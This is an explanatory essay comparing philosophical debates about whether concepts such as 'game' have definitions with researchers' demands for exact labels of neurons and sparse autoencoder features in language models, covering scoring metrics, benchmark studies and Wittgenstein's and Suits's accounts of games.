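# Concepts without definitions and the demand for precise feature labels

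## What do "concept", "definition" and "feature label" mean?

Concepts are the parts from which people build thoughts. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use the same concepts in other thoughts, about penguins or aeroplanes. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether concepts have definitions, and psychologists joined them in the twentieth century. A related question has come up in the study of AI models, where researchers write short descriptions, or labels, of what the parts of a model respond to.

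Ludwig Wittgenstein made the word "game" philosophy's standard test case. An English speaker who has used the word since childhood can say at once that chess and hide-and-seek are games and that filling in a tax return is not. She would need longer to define "game", and she might not be satisfied with her definition.

Suppose a researcher has to label a single neuron, one of the small calculating parts of a language model, from the passages of text that activate it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. The researcher can list all four, which is accurate but not very informative. She can write "various kinds of text", which applies to nearly everything. Or she can keep looking for something that the four have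 in common and that other text lacks.

### The classical theory of concepts

On the classical theory, a concept is a definition: a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something to fall under the concept. For example, a triangle is defined as a closed plane figure with three straight sides. Being closed is necessary, since nothing can be a triangle without it, but it is not sufficient, since circles are closed too. Having three straight sides is also necessary. The conditions are jointly sufficient because any figure that meets all of them has to be a triangle. The stock example from outside geometry is "bachelor". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the idea is that something falls under this concept if and only if it is an unmarried man.

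The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. A proposed definition can be too broad or too narrow to match that set. *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples of both for "square". "Four-sided, closed plane figure" is too broad because it includes trapezoids, and "red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow because it excludes blue squares. The second definition would fail even if every square ever drawn had happened to be red, because a definition must fit all possible squares, and a blue square is possible.

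Getting the extension right does not settle everything, because two different conditions can pick out exactly the same things. Nothing could be triangular without being trilateral, or vice versa, yet "three-angled" and "three-sided" seem to differ in meaning.

People were looking for definitions of this kind long before anyone had a theory of concepts. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what piety is and rejects a list of pious people or actions, because he wants to know what all pious things share. He tests each proposal by looking for a counterexample, and philosophers still do much the same in conceptual analysis. The classical theory gave them a reason to think the search for a definition could succeed.

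The theory also used the same components to explain how people learn a concept, how they apply it, and what it refers to. Someone learns the concept of a bachelor by combining the concepts "unmarried" and "man". To decide whether her neighbour is a bachelor, she checks whether he meets both conditions. The word "bachelor" refers to everyone who meets them, even people she has never met or has misjudged. The philosophers Margolis and Laurence call this an "elegantly unified account of reference determination, categorization, and learning", and a rival theory would have to give up some of that unity or find it elsewhere.

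Many words are vague, meaning that some things neither clearly fall under the word nor clearly fall outside it. Varzi (2003), *Vagueness*, uses the example of "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but for some heads of hair our usage does not settle the question, because it specifies no exact number of hairs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 180 centimetres in height, whom some people would call tall and others would not. Some classical theorists have wanted definitions to rule out such borderline cases by containing no vague terms and settling, for every possible thing, whether the word applies to it. The definition of "bachelor" as "unmarried man" does not obviously meet that standard, since boys do not become men at a particular moment. It is still a definition in the ordinary sense, but "bachelor"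 is as vague as "man" in this respect. A word can therefore have a definition that is not precise, and people who demand exact labels are asking for both a definition and precision.

### Three senses of "having a definition"

People who say that a concept has a definition may mean only that it has a membership condition, which determines what falls under the concept whether or not anybody knows the condition. The usual example is water. On a widely held view going back to Hilary Putnam in the 1970s, the word "water" referred to H2O long before anyone knew that water was H2O.

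They may also mean something stronger, that the thinker uses the condition and sorts things by checking them against it. But a condition can exist without the thinker using it. Most adults know that a number is even if it divides by two without remainder, but to classify 7,318 they look at the last digit. Someone can also use the wrong condition. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is mistaken, because arthritis is a disease of the joints, but her word "arthritis" still refers to that disease.

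Or they may mean that someone can state the condition in words, as a verbal definition. This is again a further step, because people can apply a condition without being able to state it. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the first sounds of "rice" and "lice", so they must be responding to something in the sound, but few of them could say what it is. A phonetician could, so it matters whether the person who has the concept must be able to state the condition or whether it is enough that someone can.

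In the textbook treatment of "bachelor", a defining condition exists, speakers use it, and any of them can state it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records that theorists once hoped, or just assumed, that what people use to categorise things would also determine what their concepts refer to. Researchers now distinguish a concept, a mental representation that refers to things in the world, from the body of information a person uses when applying it.

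The distinction changes what counts as evidence. The woman who cannot define "game" has failed to state a condition, but she may still be using one, and one may exist even if she is not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a philosopher who thinks concepts are abstract objects, independent of anybody's mind, need not worry if people's ideas contain no necessary and sufficient conditions, because on that view ideas are not concepts.

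### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that changes from one layer of the program to the next. Other numbers, called weights, determine these changes. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them until the predictions improve.

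A neuron is one small step in this calculation. It takes an incoming list of numbers *x*, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and, in the simplest design, replaces a negative total with zero:

*a* = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*)

Here *w* is the neuron's list of weights and *b* is a constant. The output *a* is the neuron's activation, and the neuron is active when *a* is above zero. A unit is any part of a network that has a single activation value, whether or not it is a neuron. For units, one of the three questions about definitions is easy to answer. A membership condition exists, because the arithmetic determines whether the unit is active for every possible text. The network runs on that same arithmetic, so the condition that exists is also the one in use. Whether anyone can put it into words remains open.

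Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. Another, in the image-recognition network Inception v1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known explanation of why a single neuron responds to many things. A network may have to represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each property a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, because a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the presence of one property slightly disturbs the readings for others. This interference stays low if each property is rare, since two of them seldom occur together.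 Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five artificial properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. At 80 per cent sparsity, with each property absent four times out of five, it stored four, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In this kind of scheme, called superposition, a single neuron takes part in many directions and so responds to many properties.

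Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and faces four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next token. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. If the neuron comes on in one situation, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it comes on in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the penalty, so it favours the neuron that mixes two situations over the neuron that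 a person could label.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo the mixing. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few active units out of many. If *x* is now the list of neuron activations at some token, the SAE approximates it as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

where each *d* is a fixed direction that belongs to one SAE unit, each *f*(*x*) is that unit's activation, and *b* is again a constant. In the original design, training penalises both the error in the approximation and the total amount of activation, with the result that most of the *f* values are zero at any given token. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons and gave their main SAE 4,096 units. One of these is active mainly on Arabic script, another on long strings of DNA letters. SAEs have grown since. *Qwen-Scope* (2026),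 a collection of SAEs for seven of the Qwen language models, has roughly 32,000 to 128,000 units in each, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time.

A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that responds to some property of the input. Researchers read it from a unit, now usually a unit of an SAE. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes refers to a component inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers would call the component a vehicle and the property its content. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and were not fully satisfied with any. Under the one they used, a property of the input is a feature if a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron to it. They admitted that this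 definition was slightly circular.

"Concept" also has a looser sense in this field. Barez and colleagues use it for a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts, even if it has no natural description in human terms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves the word for representations that can be used in deliberate, conscious thought. We can say that a feature corresponds to a concept in Barez and colleagues' sense without deciding whether the model thinks.

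### How a language model writes a label

Training an SAE produces thousands of unnamed units. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, a person or a model then has to name each one by examining the inputs on which it is most active and noting what they share. The resulting feature label is a short description of what the feature responds to. Papers also call it an explanation or a description. Because there are so many units, a language model usually writes the labels. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced this method in 2023, using GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2.

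Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure for labelling SAE units in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model over ten million tokens of text and record where each unit is active and how strongly. For each unit, they select 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active, mark the active tokens, and list the activation strengths after each passage. They then give the passages to a second language model and instruct it to describe concisely what the examples have in common. One of the worked examples in the instructions marks tokens from phrases such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and gives the answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

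Those instructions also require the labeller to keep the description short, leave out uninformative examples, and avoid listing several possible interpretations. Labels look like definitions partly because researchers ask for a single phrase that names a common property. They make the same request when the labeller is shown the citations and the Korean text.

The label also depends on which passages the labeller sees. Researchers often show it only the strongest cases. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), for example, GPT-5 labels each unit from the 15 responses that activate it most. Paulo and colleagues show how this can change a label. When their labeller saw only the passages that activated one feature most strongly, it wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect one thing from another. Given passages from the whole range of activation, it wrote a label for the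 same feature that covered buffers, zones and cushions, along with "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the last from the television series.

Researchers then score the labels, typically by how well they predict when the unit is active. Many people first encounter a feature through its label, because directories of features are now a common starting point for this research, according to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026).

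Some researchers want a feature's label to state exactly when the feature is active. Since the 1950s, many philosophers and psychologists have argued that most human concepts have no definition that states exactly when they apply. Does the demand for exact labels hold machines to a standard that human concepts don't meet, and if so, what should a label have to do instead?

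## What do researchers ask of a feature label, and why?

The strictest version of the demand for exact labels is that of Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treat a label *E* as standing for a set of strings, which they write ⟦*E*⟧. The label "years between 2000 and 2003", for example, stands for a set that contains "2000" and "2001" but also "the year before 2002". Given a collection *Q* of test inputs, the label explains a neuron *a* when, for every input *q* in *Q*,

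*a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* ∈ ⟦*E*⟧

In other words, the neuron is active on everything that fits the label and on nothing else. Fitting the label has to be necessary and sufficient for activating the neuron, so the condition has the same form as the definition of "bachelor". It is easier to meet than a definition in one respect, because it has to hold only for the finite collection *Q*. Nobody could test the whole of ⟦*E*⟧, because there are endlessly many ways to refer to the year 2001. Huang and colleagues therefore approximate it with a sample.

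A label that is wrong about one input fails this test, and so does a label that is wrong about all of them. To tell near misses from hopeless cases, they count the inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, and compare that number with two totals:

precision = (inputs that fit and activate) ÷ (all inputs that fit the label)

recall = (inputs that fit and activate) ÷ (all inputs that activate the neuron)

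F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall but low precision, because the feature is inactive on other uses of "stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, because it leaves out "won't stop".

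### Testing GPT-4's labels

Huang and colleagues applied their test to the labels that GPT-4 had written for OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's measure, the top 0.6 per cent.

For each label, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence, to test whether the neuron was active wherever the label implied it should be. To test whether the neuron was also active where the label didn't fit, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated it and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the activating words fitted the label. They checked the results by hand, found over 95 per cent of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones, so the scores leave out cases that a reader could take either way.

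Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. This means that, on average, a neuron was inactive on over a third of the test inputs that fitted its label, and half of the inputs that activated it did not fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a music class on Wednesdays and in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but inactive in a sentence about Thursday.

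The labels were still much more accurate than labels paired with neurons at random, which had an F1 of zero. But OpenAI's score didn't predict which of the 300 labels were more accurate, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. The lack of a strong correlation is partly to be expected, because all 300 labels had similar scores.

Huang and colleagues also ran a separate causal test, because a neuron can respond to something without the model using that response. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers rerun the prompt but replace one neuron's activation with the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran such tests on groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels changed the answers no more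 reliably than choosing at random, with labels about numbers as the one exception. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better than either. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

This last result may be better evidence about neurons than about labels, and Huang and colleagues doubt that the neuron is the right unit to study. In any case, a label could state exactly when a unit is active even if nothing later in the model depends on that unit. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) draws the same distinction between accuracy and causal role for SAE features.

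### Complaints about ordinary language

Some of the labels were hard to test because it was unclear which inputs they covered. One of GPT-4's labels was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". The opening words suggest that it includes question marks, but "specifically periods" may be meant to exclude them. Another label was "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which doesn't indicate what to expect for 1994. More than 30 per cent of the labels in OpenAI's release contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Huang and colleagues remark that explanations often need explanations of their own. Even their own example is ambiguous, since English speakers differ over whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003.

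Huang and colleagues think vagueness, ambiguity and dependence on context are useful in ordinary language. They let people say a lot in few words, because a speaker and a listener can settle on a meaning as they go. Two colleagues who disagreed about "specifically periods" could talk it over, but someone reading a label in a list of 300,000 has nobody to ask. The labeller could write in a restricted part of English with fixed interpretations, but readers would then need training to understand the labels, and the main advantage of English would be lost. Huang and colleagues would rather use a language that already has exact rules, such as a programming language. Researchers have since tried a compromise called semantic regexes, a small formal vocabulary for writing labels.

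Most labelling systems still produce English phrases, and their designers try to discourage loose ones. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its feature judge, a language model, to be wary of labels such as "things", "terms" and "important words", and to accept a comma-separated list only if the items describe a single property.

### Labels that predict activations

OpenAI originally asked less of a label. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that OpenAI's researchers showed GPT-4 the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 wrote a label, and a language model called the simulator then used the label to guess the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The label's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. A label can therefore be as vague as "mostly from the 1980s", and doesn't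 have to stand for a set, provided that a reader can use it to guess the activations well.

Even by this measure, the vast majority of the labels did poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10. The method still became common. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) list eleven studies that score labels with a simulator and only one that uses F1. They also note that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label.

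How can a label do well with a simulator and badly on precision? Huang and colleagues answer with an imaginary neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If half the test inputs that fit the label contain "2001", its precision is 0.50. OpenAI's score, however, came from ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The five strong passages all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. It makes a mistake only if "2001" turns up in one of the random passages. If a fraction *p* of all passages contain "2001", the chance of that is

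1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the mistake shows up about once in 200 attempts. The rest of the time, a label that is wrong about half of what it covers gets a perfect score.

The passages were chosen this way because most neurons are seldom active, so a small random sample might contain no activations at all. But this choice favours broad labels, because half the sample consists of inputs on which a broad label is right, and the other half rarely includes the inputs on which it is wrong.

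### Which scores can detect a bad label?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, test which scores have this kind of bias. They begin with a made-up neuron that responds to pets, and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. The label "animal" fits all six pictures, but only three activate the neuron, so its precision is 3/6. The label fits all three pictures that activate the neuron, so its recall is 3/3. The same arithmetic gives the other rows, and F1 is calculated from precision and recall.

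| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The labels "pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision, so a researcher needs both measures to choose "pet". F1, which combines them, is highest for "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this observation into two tests and applied them to 18 metrics, most of them from earlier studies. Both tests start with a correct record of which inputs fit a neuron's label. The missing labels test deletes half of the positive entries at random, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive entries at random until there are twice as many, as if the label were too broad. Either change makes the record worse, so a sound metric should give it a lower score. A metric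 passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90 per cent of neurons in every version of both tests, on real networks and in simulations.

Only five metrics passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity (a close relative of correlation), AUPRC (which combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds), and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one). Plain accuracy failed both tests because most inputs neither fit a given label nor activate its neuron, and these easy cases dominate the score.

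Extra labels lowered the correlation for 99.9 per cent of real neurons when inputs were drawn evenly from the whole dataset. They did so for only 60 per cent when half the inputs strongly activated the neuron and half were random, as in OpenAI's scoring. So correlation itself is a reasonable measure, and the fault in OpenAI's method lay in its choice of inputs.

Many of these metrics also depend on a yes or no answer to whether an input fits a label. When several people have rated an input, some metrics round the share who said yes to 1 if it is at least half and to 0 otherwise. An input that five of nine raters accepted then counts the same as one that all nine accepted. Correlation can use the share without rounding.

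Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compare three ways of combining raters' votes on whether a picture fits a label. If two out of three raters say it fits, the average is 0.67 and a majority vote gives 1. The third method, their own, assumes that there is a true answer, that each rater gets it wrong 13 per cent of the time and, in one version, that only 1 picture in 100 fits. Bayes' rule then gives a chance of about 0.06 that this picture fits. They measured the 13 per cent on clear concepts such as "lizard", where a dissenting rater has probably made a mistake, but that is less obvious when the case is borderline.

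### How accurate are labels in 2026?

The 2023 figures are for GPT-4's labels of neurons in a model released in 2019. Researchers now mostly label SAE units and have better labellers. Current scores are higher than 0.56, but they come from easier tests, and few are F1 scores.

A common test of a label is detection, in which a language model reads the label and some passages and decides which passages activate the unit. SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, includes a version of it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model and got an average score of 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. The score is therefore repeatable, but it is harder to establish whether it measures what it should. Chanin checked some of the other SAEBench tests on an artificial model whose true features he knew, but those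 features had no descriptions in words, so he could not check the labelling test this way. The labelling test also failed to separate SAEs of similar design, because the differences between them were no larger than the differences between training runs of the same design. He concludes that two of the six tests he audited, neither of them about labels, are too unreliable to use, and that the others are noisier than researchers assume.

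van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, report lower detection scores. For a small model, Pythia-160M, the averages on four collections of text lay between 0.655 and 0.688, where 0.5 is chance. These averages hide a lot of movement. When the researchers drew a fresh sample of passages from the same collection, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Rewording the labels made much less difference. For someone who wants exact labels this is discouraging, because a feature's score depends more on which passages the researcher happens to draw than on how the label is phrased.

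High scores can also come from the way researchers build the test. In fuzzing, another test that Paulo and colleagues introduced, a language model is given a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the label describes them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined about a thousand stored runs of this test on GPT-2 features. The passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule based on the number of marks, and the number expected in passages that didn't activate the feature, was right 97 per cent of the time without using the label. The language models, which were given the label, were right 84 per cent of the time.

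Chen does not find that the language models were counting marks, so their answers may well have depended on the labels, but a score of 84 per cent can't show that they did. SAEBench displays its passages without marks, so this flaw does not affect Chanin's figure. Chen also ran a test on ordinary text without such clues. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels swapped between features. Labels therefore carry some information about when a feature is active, though not a great deal on this evidence.

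Individual mistakes are easy to find in Neuronpedia, the public directory of features from which many researchers take their labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes one feature whose label was about instructions for web development. Text written to fit the label did not activate the feature at all, and the feature actually responded to the programming language Dart. Another had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up the four features that mattered most in its experiments. Three had no recorded activations to check a label against, and one of those three had no label either. The fourth had a label and recorded activations, but they did not clearly match.

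A label can also be true of a feature without singling it out. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found only 235 different labels among 722 features that human experts had labelled. The experts gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features. Their notes show that these features differ. One responds to plural nouns in algebra, for instance, and another to plural nouns in several languages. If two features are active on different inputs, the same label cannot be exact for both. A detection test won't reveal the problem, because it checks each label against one feature at a time.

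### The case for exactness

Huang and colleagues care about exact labels because people may use them to assess a model's safety, detect bias or edit the model. For example, an auditor might monitor a model through a feature labeled "deception". If the label is too broad, the feature will be inactive during some kinds of deception, and she will be falsely reassured. A precision of 0.64 would mean that the feature was inactive in more than a third of the test cases. If the label is too narrow, the feature will also be active on other things, perhaps novels about con men, and she will waste time on false alarms or learn to ignore them.

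A good average score would not protect her, because the cases she worries about are rare. A label can be wrong about every instance of something rare and still score almost perfectly on ordinary text, as the "2001" example shows. OpenAI hopes eventually to use such methods to find safety problems in its largest models, but it acknowledges that labels with high scores could do very badly on text unlike what they were tested on.

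As an example involving bias, suppose a model that assesses loan applications has a feature labelled "occupations", but the feature is active only on occupations in which most workers are women. Everything that activates the feature is an occupation, so the label has perfect recall. A reviewer who read the label would still see nothing to investigate, because it leaves out that most workers in these occupations are women.

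A label's accuracy matters even more when a researcher edits a model, because she acts on the label. If she switched off the feature with the web development label to stop a model from helping with web development, she would interfere with its handling of Dart and leave most of that help intact. In the 2023 causal test, choosing neurons to edit by their GPT-4 labels would usually have worked no better than choosing them at random.

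Defenders of exact labels can add that the network's arithmetic gives each unit an exact membership condition. Any vagueness therefore comes from the label, not the unit, so it seems fair to ask for a better description. But the argument doesn't establish that this description would be a short phrase. OpenAI's researchers warned in 2023 that some neurons may behave in ways that nobody can describe succinctly, and that others may represent concepts for which people have no words.

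## What does Wittgenstein's example of games show?

People use many words they would struggle to define briefly. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that some of these words have no definition to find. After describing simple imaginary uses of language, which he calls language-games, he pictures a reader complaining that he has never explained what makes any of them language. Wittgenstein admits this, but denies that they have any one thing in common. He claims that we call them all "language" because they are related to one another in many different ways, and he uses games to explain what he means.

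### Looking for a common property

Wittgenstein finds no feature that all games share. He tells anyone who assumes there must be one, because we call them all games, "Don't think, but look!" He goes through board games, card games and ball games, testing one candidate after another. He asks whether they are all amusing, and suggests comparing chess with noughts and crosses. Patience, a card game for one, has no competition between players. When a child throws a ball at a wall and catches it, nobody wins or loses. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different kinds. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but lacks most of the other characteristics.

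Wittgenstein finds that some similarities drop out and others appear as he moves from one group of games to the next. He calls these overlapping similarities family resemblances, because build, eye colour, gait and temperament overlap in the same way among relatives. He also compares the concept of number to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even if no single fibre runs through its whole length.

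A small table shows how a category can work like this.

| Game | Two or more players | Winning and losing | Physical skill | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Catch | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Thumb wrestling | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fairground ring toss | no | yes | yes | yes |

Any two of these games share two properties, but each property is missing from one game, so none is common to all four. *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts* (Al Zoubi, 2016) reproduces a similar diagram by the philosopher Renford Bambrough, with five objects and five features.

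The resemblances can be looser than this. Coliva (2025), in *Morphology, Knowledge and Understanding*, compares tennis, solitaire and playing with dolls. People can win or lose at both tennis and solitaire, and they can play both solitaire and dolls alone. Tennis and playing with dolls share neither property, so only solitaire connects them. After Wittgenstein, the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis measured family resemblance in everyday categories.

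The table doesn't prove that games are a category of this kind, because it has only four columns and a fifth might have "yes" in every row. Wittgenstein looked at many games and found no property common to all of them, which is some evidence that none exists, but such a property could be hard to see. Midgley, in *The Game Game* (1974), objects that we have to think before we look, or we won't know what to look for. She also finds it odd that Wittgenstein relies on the metaphor of a language-game, since a metaphor seldom works unless people know what the things it is drawn from have in common.

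### Blurred edges

Wittgenstein also claims that the word "game" has no fixed boundary. Anyone can draw one, he writes, but nobody has so far, and this never troubled people who used the word. He makes this claim close to his claim that games have no common property, but neither implies the other. All bachelors are unmarried men, yet "bachelor" is vague. If a courier charges extra for any parcel that is over a metre long or weighs over 20 kilograms, the category of parcels that cost extra has an exact boundary, but a long, light parcel and a short, heavy one qualify for different reasons.

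Wittgenstein argues that people can use a concept even if its boundary is blurred. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area, and held that an area with vague boundaries is not an area at all. Wittgenstein answers with the example of someone in a city square who points with his hand and says "Stand roughly there". The instruction makes perfect sense, although the speaker has drawn no line on the ground. Similarly, people could measure a distance in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres. Wittgenstein agrees that a special purpose may require a boundary, so he can accept Frege's demand for one in logic, where borderline cases cause trouble.

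Wittgenstein imagines explaining what a game is by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are called "games". In his view, the teacher knows no more about the boundary than this explanation conveys, so it isn't a substitute for a definition that the teacher knows but can't express. If somebody else drew a sharp boundary, Wittgenstein would not recognise it as the one he had always had in mind. He would call the result a different concept, though one related to his own. He therefore denies that people can state a definition of "game", that they use an unstated one, and that their usage has settled every case.

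Two later ideas concern unforeseen cases. Friedrich Waismann, who had planned to write a book with Wittgenstein, introduced the term "open texture" for the possibility that a case will arise that existing usage doesn't settle. *Philosophical Investigations* gives the example of a chair that vanishes when someone goes to fetch it, reappears, and later seems to vanish again. Few people have a rule for whether to call this a chair, or have felt the need for one. Open texture differs from vagueness because a word can have it without having any borderline cases at present. In 1956 Morris Weitz applied a related idea to art. He called a concept closed if someone can list all the conditions for falling under it, as with a triangle, and open if new cases may require a decision about whether to extend it. He argued that art is an open concept because artists keep producing works that earlier definitions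 didn't allow for.

### Suits's definition of a game

Bernard Suits looked for a feature that all games share and believed he had found it. In *What Is a Game?* (1967), he observes that a golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could put it there by hand. Instead, she walks several hundred yards away and hits it with a stick.

Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, builds this into a definition with four parts. A player tries to bring about a state of affairs that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. She uses only the means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. And she accepts the rules only because they make the activity possible. In boxing, for example, shooting an opponent would keep him down for a count of ten, but it would not win the match. Suits's shorter version, which he calls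 only approximately accurate, is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The part about the player's attitude excludes many activities that otherwise look similar. For example, someone who tries to stop a murder but refuses to kill the attacker also restricts herself to less efficient means. She does so because she thinks killing is wrong, so she isn't playing a game. This helps to explain how Wittgenstein could have missed the common property, if there is one, because someone watching golf can't see the player's reason for using clubs. Juul, in *Ring a Ring o' Roses as a Game*, quotes Suits's less charitable explanation that Wittgenstein had already decided that games are indefinable, so "his look was fleeting, and he saw very little".

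Suits's definition fits some of Wittgenstein's own examples better than others. It fits patience well, because the player wants the cards in order but the rules forbid simply sorting them. Chess is harder, because the goal is to immobilise the opponent's king, and in 1967 Suits could describe this only "in terms of the rules of chess". His later definition requires a goal that we can describe independently of any game. We could list the winning arrangements of the pieces, but we would need the rules to know which ones to list. The child with the ball is playing a game if she has set herself the task of catching it, and perhaps not if she is just passing the time.

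Ring-a-ring-a-roses is a worse problem for Suits's definition. The song is hardly an obstacle to falling down, even though the children could fall down without singing first. Playing with dolls usually has no goal of the kind the definition requires. Suits concedes that games of pure chance only "almost conform" to his definition, because they involve no skill.

A defender can reply that ring-a-ring-a-roses is really a song with movements, and that children with dolls are playing without playing a game. This reply is reasonable in English but less convincing in German. Juul points out in *What is a Game redux* that Wittgenstein's word was *Spiel*, which covers much of what English speakers call play. If the defender excludes these cases only because they don't fit, he is drawing a new boundary, which Wittgenstein said anyone could do.

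Philosophers still disagree about whether Suits refuted Wittgenstein. Thomas Hurka and others think he did. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position on the definability of "game"* replies that Wittgenstein objected only to the assumption that every definition must state an essence, and that Suits doesn't find a feature common to all games anyway. *On the Concept of a Game* argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient.

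Arjoranta usefully separates definitions of words from definitions of things. Suits may well have defined an important kind of activity that includes golf, patience and most sports. If so, many very different games do have something in common, and Wittgenstein was too quick to rule this out. But Suits has probably not defined the word "game" as people use it.

### Wierzbicka's definition

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has also tried to define "game", by a different method. Goddard (1998) explains in *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives* that she holds that all languages share a small set of basic meanings, about 60 at the time, that nobody can define without circularity, such as "want", "know", "do" and "good". She defines other words by paraphrasing them in these terms. For instance, someone who lies says something she knows is not true because she wants another person to think it is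 true, and people think it is bad to do this.

Wierzbicka's account of "game" has seven components. Games are things that people do for some time and for pleasure. The players are in a world apart from ordinary reality, they have well-defined goals and rules, and nobody knows exactly what will happen.

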